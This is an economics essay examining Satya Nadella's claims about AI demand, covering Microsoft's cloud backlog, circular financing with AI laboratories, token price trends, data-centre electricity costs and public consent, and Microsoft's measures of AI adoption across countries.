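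A large part of Microsoft's backlog comes from two AI laboratories. Besides OpenAI's promise to spend $250 billion, Anthropic has committed to paying for at least $44.9 billion of Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). If the backlog includes both promises in full, they make up 44% of it. OpenAI has already used some of its $250 billion, but the two laboratories still account for 39% after subtracting everything OpenAI paid Microsoft from July 2025 to September 2026, which overstates the amount used. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a $625 billion backlog.

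OpenAI is also a large Microsoft customer. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of the total and more than the Xbox business or search advertising. In the previous financial year it brought in $24.1 billion, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), from the German site dasTECHNO. OpenAI's unpaid bills to Microsoft rose from $6 billion in June to $7.2 billion at the end of September. An increase is to be expected when a customer is buying more, but it adds to what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI ran out of money. OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis reported by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

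This is awkward for Nadella, who said on an earnings call in October 2024 that Microsoft turned away businesses that wanted to rent chips for training models, because many were technology firms "using VC money to buy a bunch of GPUs" (VC is venture capital, which funds young companies). He said Microsoft was going after "the real demand", from ordinary businesses and from users of its own products. If it had served only companies training large models, he added, it would still have been waiting for a customer with real demand. By that standard, a backlog that is two-fifths orders from AI laboratories is worth less than its size suggests, at least until it is clear who pays the laboratories.

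Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026 that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. After an operating profit in the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that their holders can convert into shares.

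On these figures, customers paid for about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs, whereas the venture-backed firms of 2024 that Nadella described relied on investors' money. Some of Anthropic's customers are technology companies, so not all of the $17 billion came from the wider economy. But its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, so people clearly want what it sells.

The filing also disclosed that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic had to pay it in equal parts over seven years, roughly the length of its Microsoft contract, it would owe $128 billion a year, nearly twice its annual revenue at that rate. Revenue could reach that level quickly at its recent growth rate, but growth had already slowed from about 144% to about 47% a quarter. Most of Anthropic's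 own customers have made no such commitments and "can walk at any time", according to the title of another Fortune article, about the company's IPO prospectus.

The safety of a backlog therefore depends on whether the customer can pay. Anthropic records the $44.9 billion as a commitment, and Microsoft includes it in the expected income it uses to justify new data centres. Both companies are relying on money from Anthropic's customers, and neither would get it if those customers left.

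### Suppliers who fund their customers

Some suppliers also invest in their customers. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity that would run on Nvidia's chips. Critics call such deals circular financing, because a supplier's money can come back to it as revenue.

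Microsoft had ordinary reasons to invest in a customer. Anthropic needed computing power sooner than it could pay for it, and Microsoft knew more about Anthropic's prospects than a bank would. If Anthropic succeeds, Microsoft gains as both shareholder and supplier. Car makers also lend customers the money to buy their cars, and people still regard those as real sales.

The danger is that the supplier's sales figures overstate demand for its product. If Microsoft invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Azure, Microsoft reports $5 billion of revenue. It does not deduct the investment from its profits, because it received shares in return. Anyone who looked only at sales would think a customer had spent $5 billion of its own money. The shares may turn out to be worthless after the revenue has already helped to justify another data centre.

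These deals can obscure Nadella's telltale sign of a bubble. Circular financing creates the appearance of demand, so people can take longer to notice that outside customers are missing, as happened with equipment makers' loans in the telecoms boom.

In the Anthropic deal, though, the $15 billion from the suppliers, Microsoft and Nvidia, covers at most half of the $30 billion purchase, so the rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was more than $15 billion. The deal would have been much more worrying if the suppliers had put in the full $30 billion and Anthropic had sold almost nothing.

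The investments also affect reported profits even when no money changes hands. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's pre-tax profit included $9.5 billion of gains from its investments in Anthropic. A year later, Alphabet recorded a paper loss of $8.7 billion on its investments. One analyst traced the loss to its stake in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. When AI companies' valuations rise, their suppliers report higher profits, which can push up the suppliers' own share prices. Falling valuations have the opposite effect.

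### Growth from building

Nadella's point that building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it needs one correction, for imported equipment. The usual formula is

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The formula subtracts imports because GDP measures what a country produces, while the other terms include everything it buys. Suppose an American company spends $100 billion on data centres in the United States and $60 billion of that goes on chips and other equipment from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so American GDP rises by $40 billion, the part that Americans produced. The other $60 billion counts towards Taiwan's GDP.

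Growth also depends on the change in spending. If the company spends another $100 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, because the previous year's GDP already included $40 billion of such work. If it stops spending, GDP falls by $40 billion, even though the data centres may still be doing useful work.

Economists' estimates of how much AI contributed to American economic growth in 2025 differ widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of the year. Excluding that investment, the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Furman cautioned that other industries would probably have grown faster without the AI boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. His category also includes much equipment and software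 unrelated to AI. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to American growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment was imported.

By Otto's figures, capital expenditure rises by $386 billion in 2026, from $404 billion to $790 billion, which is about 1.2% of an American economy of roughly $32 trillion. That is an upper limit on the direct contribution to American GDP, because it assumes that every data centre is built in America and every chip is made there. If a quarter of the increase went to other countries and 60% of the rest paid for imports, about $116 billion would remain, or a little under 0.4% of GDP. Both shares are guesses, but not extreme ones, given that half of Microsoft's capital spending goes abroad.

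A contribution of 0.4 percentage points is substantial when the economy grows by around 2% a year, but it is much smaller than headlines about AI carrying the whole American economy suggest. Nadella was right to call growth "driven by capital expenses" a "narrow point in time calculation". If anything, he understated the problem, because such growth stops as soon as spending levels off, even without a crash, and by 2027 it would take $1.2 trillion of spending to keep it going.

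### How a shortfall would spread

If customers bought much less AI in 2027 than the industry expects, share prices would probably fall first, since investors can sell in seconds and a hyperscaler takes months to change its plans. The fall would start with the companies that depend most on future growth, then reach their suppliers and shareholders through the investments described above.

Share prices matter more to the build-out than they did when the hyperscalers paid for everything from their own cash. Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of equity in June 2026, when investors were keen. After a large fall in its share price, it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Alphabet could choose to build less instead, but a loss-making laboratory that needs new investors every year does not have that option. Its promises to buy computing would be in doubt just as the hyperscalers needed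 the money.

*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, described how the industry was moving from paying out of its cash flow to borrowing. A growing share of the loans came from private credit funds, which are investment funds that lend directly to companies. If a company's shares fall, its shareholders lose money, but if it can't repay its loans, its lenders may fail too. Private credit funds also publish less about their loans than banks do, so a few defaults could make investors suspicious of all the funds. Sound companies would then have to pay more to borrow.

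Companies would respond by cancelling projects, but they could not cancel everything because they have made long commitments of their own. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of them, some stretching past 2031. That is more than two years of Alphabet's revenue. New orders for chips would be easier to cut, and chipmakers could suffer badly even if spending only stopped rising. If the industry spent $790 billion again in 2027, that would be $410 billion less than analysts expected. Suppliers that had expanded to meet the higher figure would have factories and workers they didn't need.

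Households would feel the fall through their savings. Americans own a great many shares, directly and through pensions, and tend to spend a little less when these lose value. A common rule of thumb is that they cut spending by about three cents a year for each dollar lost. The economist Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-highest official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. By the rule of thumb, households would then spend about $600 billion a year less, almost 2% of GDP. This would spread the damage to shops and restaurants that have nothing to do with AI, and many of the households cutting back would have no connection to it either.

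The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 estimated that a moderate fall in the valuations of AI companies, combined with tighter credit, would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points. World growth had been a little over 3%, so this would be a slowdown, not a recession. This estimate does not conflict with Gopinath's, because she assumed a far larger fall in share prices. Neither estimate shows how likely such a fall is.

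### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Share prices fell in the autumn. Alphabet's dropped by more than 11% in the hours after it published its results on 28 October, a loss of over $280 billion, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon's fell by 7% the next day. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes most large American technology companies, fell by 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The PHLX index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The chipmakers' larger loss fits the idea that a slowdown in the AI build-out would hurt them most.

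Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, gave several causes for the fall on 5 November. Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what return it would bring, and whether the Democrats' victory in that week's midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The first two worries are close to Nadella's, but the one about construction has little to do with whether AI is useful. Limits on construction would hurt Nvidia but might help companies that already own data centres, since computing would be scarcer and rents higher.

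The fall does not prove that AI shares had been in a bubble. A small cut in expected long-term growth can reduce a share's value by a quarter, and investors might have had good reason to expect the higher growth. Alphabet's search business grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and one investor feared that AI was "cannibalizing the franchise". If so, Alphabet's shares fell partly because people were using AI. Neither index had fallen by the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. The Nasdaq was at 24,187 on 4 December, slightly lower than a month before.

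Nor does the fall show that the danger had passed. Prices can drop by a quarter and still be too high.

The best evidence against a glut is that the hyperscalers could not meet demand. Stanciuc reports that in July 2026 Microsoft executives told Business Insider the company was so short of computing capacity that it served its own Copilot assistants before its Azure customers. Microsoft also raised its cloud staff's sales targets by 30% at the same time. Three months later its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply". She said some capacity that Microsoft had planned to get from other firms had arrived late. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up".

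A company that has to turn customers away has not yet built too much, whereas the telecoms companies of 2000 had capacity they could not sell. But the shortage shows only that people wanted more computing at 2026 prices, not that they will want enough in 2029 to pay for chips ordered in 2027. Some of the demand also comes from laboratories that are relying on future growth to meet their commitments, and it would shrink quickly if their investors lost patience.

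Microsoft's choice to favour Copilot is more encouraging for Nadella. Businesses in many industries buy Copilot for their staff, so its users are closer than an AI laboratory to the customers outside tech that his argument depends on. In the report before October's, Microsoft counted 30 million paid Copilot subscriptions, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. It gave no new total in October, saying only that the number of customers paying by usage had grown by more than 75%.

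## Token prices, electricity and public consent

A hyperscaler short of capacity can build more data centres or get more tokens out of each one. At Davos, Nadella said "tokens per dollar per watt" had to keep improving in every country, and claimed that GDP growth in any place would be "directly correlated" with this figure.

### Tokens per dollar per watt

The phrase combines the number of tokens a data centre produces per unit of energy with the number it produces per dollar. A watt is one joule per second, so a server that draws 100,000 watts and produces 100,000 tokens a second gets one token from each joule. At that rate, a million tokens take a million joules, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 3 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

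Suppose the server costs $4 million and runs at full load for five years. It produces nearly 16 trillion tokens, so the hardware costs about 25 cents per million tokens, nine times as much as the electricity. If customers keep it busy only half the time, the hardware cost doubles to 50 cents. With these figures, which are invented but not unrealistic, doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of a token by about a tenth.

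Electricity matters more as a limit than as a cost. A data centre can't run more servers than its grid connection can supply, so an operator that gets more tokens from each joule can sell more. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, therefore measures how many agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) a system can serve per megawatt.

New chips produce more tokens per megawatt and per dollar, though the two gains are not equal. NVIDIA claims that on one large model its GB300 system produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the older H200, but only up to 10 times as many per dollar, presumably because the new machines cost more. These are the seller's best cases, and results vary with the model and with how fast each user wants an answer.

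Software also helps. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much of this work, probably because of both better software and more suitable chips. Larger models produce fewer tokens from the same computing because they do more arithmetic for each one. Construction costs and electricity prices affect only the number of tokens per dollar.

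Taken literally, the combined measure would fall by half if a company built a second, identical data centre, even though efficiency had not changed. Tokens, dollars and watts would all double, but the measure divides tokens by both dollars and watts. Nadella presumably means that tokens per dollar and tokens per watt should both rise. Even these ratios treat all tokens as equally useful, so an operator could improve them by replacing a good model with a small, poor one.

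### How fast prices are falling

Nadella's claim that token prices halve every three months implies a sixteenfold fall in a year. This is close to the best estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

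The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that suppliers can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers.

An older price analysis by Epoch AI, the research group that published their work, includes one case that almost exactly matches Nadella's rate. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched its score on a well-known test of general knowledge for 18 cents per million, a price drop of a little over sixteenfold a year. Annual declines in other cases ranged from ninefold to 900-fold.

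But Nadella spoke of "token pricing", and the price of a token falls much more slowly than the price of a given result. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected the list prices of more than 3,000 models. In the November version, the price of the same model fell by about 7% a year, and the price of a token of constant quality by about 40%. Suppliers seldom cut the price of an existing model by much, but they release new models that do the same work for less, so customers save only if they switch. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also found much slower falls than Nadella described, with prices halving in 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and in 1.55 years for the middle class.

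Two other estimates of how fast the cost of a given level of performance is falling are closer to Nadella's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at fivefold to tenfold a year, and CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts it at about thirtyfold.

| What the buyer gets | Estimate | Price after a year, starting from $1 |
|---|---|---|
| A token | Nadella at Davos | 6 cents |
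| A fixed test score, as cheaply as possible | Roodman and Bye | 8 cents |
| A fixed test score | *The Price of Progress* | 10–20 cents |
| A fixed level of capability, by cost per task | CatalystNeuro | 3 cents |
| A token from one of the cheapest models | Du | 53 cents |
| A token of constant quality | Zhu | 60 cents |
| A token from the same model | Zhu | 93 cents |

None of these figures is very firm. In September, Zhu had estimated that prices at constant quality fell 52% a year, but his estimate changed greatly when he left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that prices may be low partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses. This probably had little effect on Anthropic's prices by the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue nearly covered its operating costs.

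Nadella's claim that GDP growth will track tokens per dollar per watt has little support. He introduced it with the words "If you buy my entire argument" and gave no data. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI had been getting cheaper at about the same rapid rate for five years, but world economic growth did not speed up to match over that time. If a country spends 0.5% of its GDP on AI and the price halves, it makes a one-time saving of 0.25% of GDP. Any further gain has to come from new uses. Tokens also cross borders easily. A Swiss bank can use tokens from a Norwegian data centre, so efficient production in Norway may help Swiss growth as much as Norwegian growth. Nadella made a similar point in the same session, when he told Fink that where a data centre runs is "the least important thing" for a firm's control over its knowledge.

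### The cost of a task

Suppose an AI task costs a company $1 today and token prices halve every three months. After a year, the task costs about 6 cents if it still takes the same number of tokens. If the company instead gives it to an agent that uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs $1.25, a quarter more than it does today, even though the price of a token has fallen by 94%.

Twenty times is not an extreme assumption, since a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* puts agents' work at 20 to 100 turns per task. In each turn, the model reads what has happened so far and decides what to do next. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted cost of a completed task had fallen. This can be consistent with the much lower costs in the table, which are for buyers who want the cheapest model that meets an old standard of performance. Many buyers instead move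 to newer models that reason at greater length.

Agents can also make the average price of a token misleading. Suppose an agent takes 20 turns and each adds 1,000 new tokens. Since it rereads all the earlier text on each turn, it processes 210,000 tokens in all, of which 190,000 are repeats. Suppliers store (or "cache") the repeated text and charge much less for it. If they charge a tenth of the usual price for repeats, the agent's bill is the same as for 39,000 ordinary tokens. The average price per token is then 81% below the list price, although no supplier has cut its prices.

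At $1.25, the agent may still be a bargain if it finishes work that would have taken a person an afternoon. Nadella's "local surplus" depends on the difference between what the task is worth and what it costs.

### "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence"

Nadella discussed this difference in a blog essay, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, on 6 December 2026. The first frontier is building more capable AI. The second, which he calls the "cost-to-outcome frontier", is getting useful results from AI at the lowest cost. He thinks the race to do this has barely begun, and that pursuing the first frontier without the second is like building a railway to nowhere. He writes that "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it," which is more cautious than his claim about GDP at Davos.

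The essay draws on a 1961 paper by the economist George Stigler about how long a buyer should search for a good price. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200. One quote averages $150, the best of two $133, the best of three $125 and the best of four $120. If getting each quote takes $6 worth of time, the buyer should stop at three, because the fourth would save only $5. A buyer who needs ten of the item would save $50 with the fourth quote and should keep searching. Searching longer is more worthwhile when prices vary widely and when the purchase is large.

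Nadella applies the same reasoning to AI and asks "how much intelligence the task is worth". Suppose a small model handles insurance claims for 1 cent each and gets 95% right, while a large one costs 30 cents per claim and gets 99% right. For every 100 claims, the large model costs $29 more and avoids four mistakes. It is worth using if a mistake costs the company more than $7.25.

A firm can use different models for different claims. Nadella recommends using "decision engines", small classifiers that choose from a fixed set of options in milliseconds, to decide when a task needs a large model. Suppose a classifier costs a tenth of a cent per claim and sends the hardest 10% to the large model at 30 cents each and the rest to a small model at one cent each. A million claims then cost $40,000, compared with $300,000 if the large model handles them all.

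His main example is a system that Microsoft built with Unilever, the consumer-goods company, to process trade claims. They started with a leading model, used it to build a test and collect data, and then tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, until these did about as well on the test. Nadella says the new system costs "a fraction" as much, but gives no figure.

The comparison with Stigler is useful but incomplete, because the shopper knows how widely prices vary, while a firm rarely knows in advance which claims a small model will get wrong. If the classifier mistakes a hard claim for an easy one, the firm saves 29 cents and may lose far more. This is presumably why so much of Nadella's advice is about testing models on a firm's own work. He also has a commercial interest in this advice, since he praises GitHub Copilot Fusion, a Microsoft product that combines several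 models to save money on coding. But Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, which would earn less if its customers followed his advice.

### What cheaper models do to revenue

In the claims example, the supplier of the large model now receives $30,000 instead of $300,000, so it needs ten times as many claims to earn what it did before. Even without a classifier, switching to a slightly weaker model can save a lot of money. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of the best ones at a sixth of the cost.

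This was happening by the autumn of 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that one index of token prices had fallen by 54% since late May, to just under $1 per million tokens. Another index, which the payments company Ramp bases on what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen by 48% since late February. Some customers had moved to cheaper open-weight models, and both AI companies had cut their own prices. In August and September, token use among Ramp's customers kept rising while their spending stayed flat, which Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had not seen before. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending rose by only 1.65% in October.

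Optimists usually reply with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. But revenue rises only if the increase in use more than offsets the lower price. If the price falls by 48%, customers have to use 92% more tokens for the supplier to earn the same. In August and September, use grew just about enough to offset the lower prices.

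A few flat months don't prove that demand has run out, and Ramp's data cover only its own customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue. But Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what the two laboratories earn from Ramp's customers. The typical firm in that 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, so it has a strong reason to try Nadella's methods.

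Data centre owners care about how much each chip earns, which can hold steady even as token prices fall. If better software doubles the number of tokens a chip produces and the price of a token halves, the chip earns the same, as long as customers buy all the tokens. But if customers switch to small models that need a tenth of the computing, the chip will sit idle some of the time unless they give it ten times as many tasks.

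If Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had to earn the roughly $136 billion a year that their 2026 equipment requires entirely from tokens at $1 per million, they would have to sell 136 quadrillion tokens a year. At 50 cents per million, they would have to sell twice as many. Cheaper tokens help AI to spread, which Nadella's condition requires, but they also increase the amount of use needed to pay for the build-out.

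### The argument about social permission

Every extra token also takes some electricity. At Davos Nadella said the public would soon stop letting AI use it if tokens were "not improving health outcomes, education outcomes, public sector efficiency, private sector competitiveness". Companies can build some of their own power supply in the United States, he added, but he thought data centres should connect to the public grid in the long run. They would then share power lines and power stations with households, which is why consent matters. (In many poorer countries the grid is also a limit on using AI at all.)

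One of Nadella's examples was a doctor who has more time for patients because AI writes the notes and enters the billing codes. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) jokingly raises the possibility that the software would also look for reasons to bill a routine visit as a more expensive one. A tool that is very useful to a hospital can still leave its patients worse off.

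Nadella's argument also doesn't explain why people who benefit from AI would accept a data centre in their town. A town near a data centre has to live with noise, construction and possibly higher bills, but it gets the same benefit from an AI-assisted drug as a town a thousand miles away. Its residents could be enthusiastic about AI and still want the data centre built elsewhere. They might also accept one that does nothing useful for them if it pays enough local tax. AI had around a billion users by late 2025, yet in a poll that year by the news site Heatmap, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby.

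### Who pays for the electricity

Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that they would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The clearest evidence that they raise other people's bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day to $270 for the year beginning in June 2025, and to $329, the highest the rules allowed, for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost for the year beginning in June 2025 to data centres, including ones not yet built.

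The rise from $29 to $329 adds about $18 a month to the bill of a household that needs 2 kilowatts at peak times, if its utility passes on the full amount.

People probably also blame AI for electricity price increases it did not cause. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Much of the national increase came from costs such as replacing old poles and wires, repairing storm damage and preventing wildfires.

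New demand can lower electricity prices because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the price has to be 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover the cost. A data centre that buys another billion kilowatt-hours lowers the price to 9.1 cents if the grid has spare capacity. If serving the data centre adds $200 million a year to the grid's costs, the price rises to 10.9 cents.

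The two findings are compatible because the study of the states ends in 2024, before PJM's expensive auctions took effect, and many grids had spare capacity until then. So AI probably contributed little to the rise in American electricity bills up to 2024, but a good deal to the rise in PJM's region since.

Microsoft responded to the complaints a week before Nadella spoke at Davos. On 13 January 2026 it promised communities near its American data centres that it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its power, put back more water than it uses, and not ask for cuts in local property taxes. It also promised local jobs, training and support for charities. Few of these promises depend on whether AI improves health or education. Microsoft evidently thought that consent to a data centre depends at least as much on who pays for it as on what it produces.

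The promise about electricity is incomplete. In an auction like PJM's, every buyer pays the same price, so a data centre can pay its own bill in full and still raise the price for everyone else, unless it also brings enough new supply to meet its demand.

### Local opposition and the midterms

Local opponents had begun to stop data centre projects before Nadella gave his warning. Data Center Watch, which tracks their campaigns, counted $98 billion of American projects that opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That October, Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

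In the November 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by the news site Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. American voters had not withdrawn their permission nationally, but some communities had, which is still a problem for the hyperscalers because they need local approval for each site.

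Candidates also campaigned on jobs lost to AI and on children's use of chatbots. More useful AI would not resolve these complaints, and it could worsen the complaint about jobs, as Nadella's warning about hollowed-out industries implies.

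## How AI use spreads to other industries and countries

Besides the capital, policies and modern grid that Nadella said a country needs, AI's spread depends on telecoms networks to deliver the tokens, people with the skills to use AI, and uses that make sense locally. He thought skills mattered most. He didn't consider AI models an obstacle because, as he said in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella interacts at World Economic Forum session in Davos*, they are "pretty much available everywhere".

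Storyboard18's *From Indian farms to global markets* (2026) reports Nadella's view that know-how is already widespread and broadly similar across regions, while commitment, risk capital and the readiness of large companies to push AI differ a great deal. He seems to have had software developers in mind, not the ordinary workers who would have to learn to use what the developers make.

### The farmer and the foreign half

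Nadella had already told the story of the Indian farmer at Davos in 2023. According to the World Economic Forum's *Satya Nadella on How ChatGPT is Helping Villagers in India*, he introduced it then as "a demo I saw" and explained that an open-source project was making translation between Indian languages free to anyone building an application in India. This version shows more clearly than the one he told Fink that, besides an AI model, the farmer needed a public translation service, an internet connection and a subsidy programme that a chatbot could deal with. A farmer in a country without these would have got nothing from the same model.

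Nadella's claim that half of Microsoft's capital spending goes outside the United States is hard to check, because the company doesn't break this spending down by country. *WSJ Flags Microsoft's Quiet AI Reporting Gap* (Anderson, 2026) reports the Wall Street Journal's complaint that Microsoft stands out among technology giants for how little it reveals about its AI business, including capital expenditure. The closest available evidence is from January 2025, when Brad Smith wrote that Microsoft would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States. That would leave less than half for other countries, so Nadella's figure is plausible, if perhaps rounded up.

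Money spent abroad can still go mostly to rich countries. In 2025 Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in Britain and $17.5 billion in India, each over four years and including running costs. That is about $700 per working-age person in Britain and $18 in India. These sums suggest where Microsoft expects paying customers, but they don't measure who will get to use AI, because a data centre can serve users in other countries.

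### How Microsoft counts AI users

Microsoft regularly estimates what share of each country's people aged 15 to 64 use AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method, which multiplies three numbers:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The first number comes from Windows computers whose users let Microsoft collect usage data. Microsoft counts the users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, since they probably do most of their computing elsewhere. The 90 minutes appear to cover any kind of activity, so a single visit to a chatbot could count someone as an AI user.

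In some countries, particularly in Europe, most people refuse to share their data, so Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the world average. Suppose that 60% of users worldwide share data but only 15% do in one country, which is a quarter of the world rate. The country's own figure gets a weight of one quarter and the world average gets three quarters. If 45% of the country's sharing users use AI and the world average is 20%, Microsoft's estimate for the country is about 26%. The estimate for a country with high AI use but little data sharing will therefore be fairly close to the world average.

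For the second number, Microsoft estimates how many computers and tablets there are per person. It scales the results as if 10% of people in the country with the fewest devices per person had one. Misra and colleagues explain that estimates for poor countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. But the estimates for the poorest countries then depend heavily on the 10% figure, which Microsoft chose.

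The method is weakest for phones, because Microsoft infers AI use on them from general web traffic. Suppose 10% of a country's people use AI on a computer, and phones there generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers. Microsoft assumes that 15% use AI on a phone. It adds the two figures and subtracts 1.5% (10% of 15%) for people who do both, which gives 23.5%. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the right answer would be 15%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than they assume. This matters most in places such as rural India, where many people have a phone and no computer.

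The method also misses AI inside other products. The 19 services don't include the bot that helped Nadella's farmer, a hospital's scheduling software or the system that speeds up a clinical trial. But someone who asks ChatGPT for one cartoon in three months counts as a user. Microsoft's figures therefore give a reasonable idea of how many people use chatbots directly, but they are a poor measure of how many benefit from AI.

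### The gap between North and South

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North and a Global South. According to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), the North means rich industrial countries, including Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, and the South means developing countries.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
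| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 26.3% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 28.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 31.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 33.0% |

The 2025 figures are from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 are from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released the second-quarter figures on 21 September. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 73.3%, ahead of Singapore with 64.3%, according to البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which was the first-quarter figure.

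The first two rows cover half-years and the last two cover quarters, which may make growth look slower in the last row. If each figure is an average for its period, world use rose by 0.2 points a month during 2025 and by about 0.33 points a month after that, with no slowdown in the second quarter.

Microsoft emphasises the widening gap in AI use between the North and the South. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, use rose by 5.9 percentage points in the North and 3.1 in the South. But proportional growth was similar, at 26% in the North and 24% in the South, and the North's rate of use went from about 1.75 times the South's to 1.78 times. A gap in points always widens when two groups grow at the same percentage rate from different starting levels, so these figures don't show that adoption is slowing in poor countries.

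The figures show that the South is not catching up with the North. At its pace over this period, the South would need more than four years to reach the level the North had already reached. Nadella's condition was that benefits be "much more evenly spread", but by this measure the spread was no more even in mid-2026 than a year earlier.

### What holds countries back

Income explains much of the difference between countries. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a country's rank in GDP per person and its rank in AI use (1 would be a perfect match). Jordan is one exception. Its GDP per person was under $5,000, but 25% of its working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, almost the same share as in the United States.

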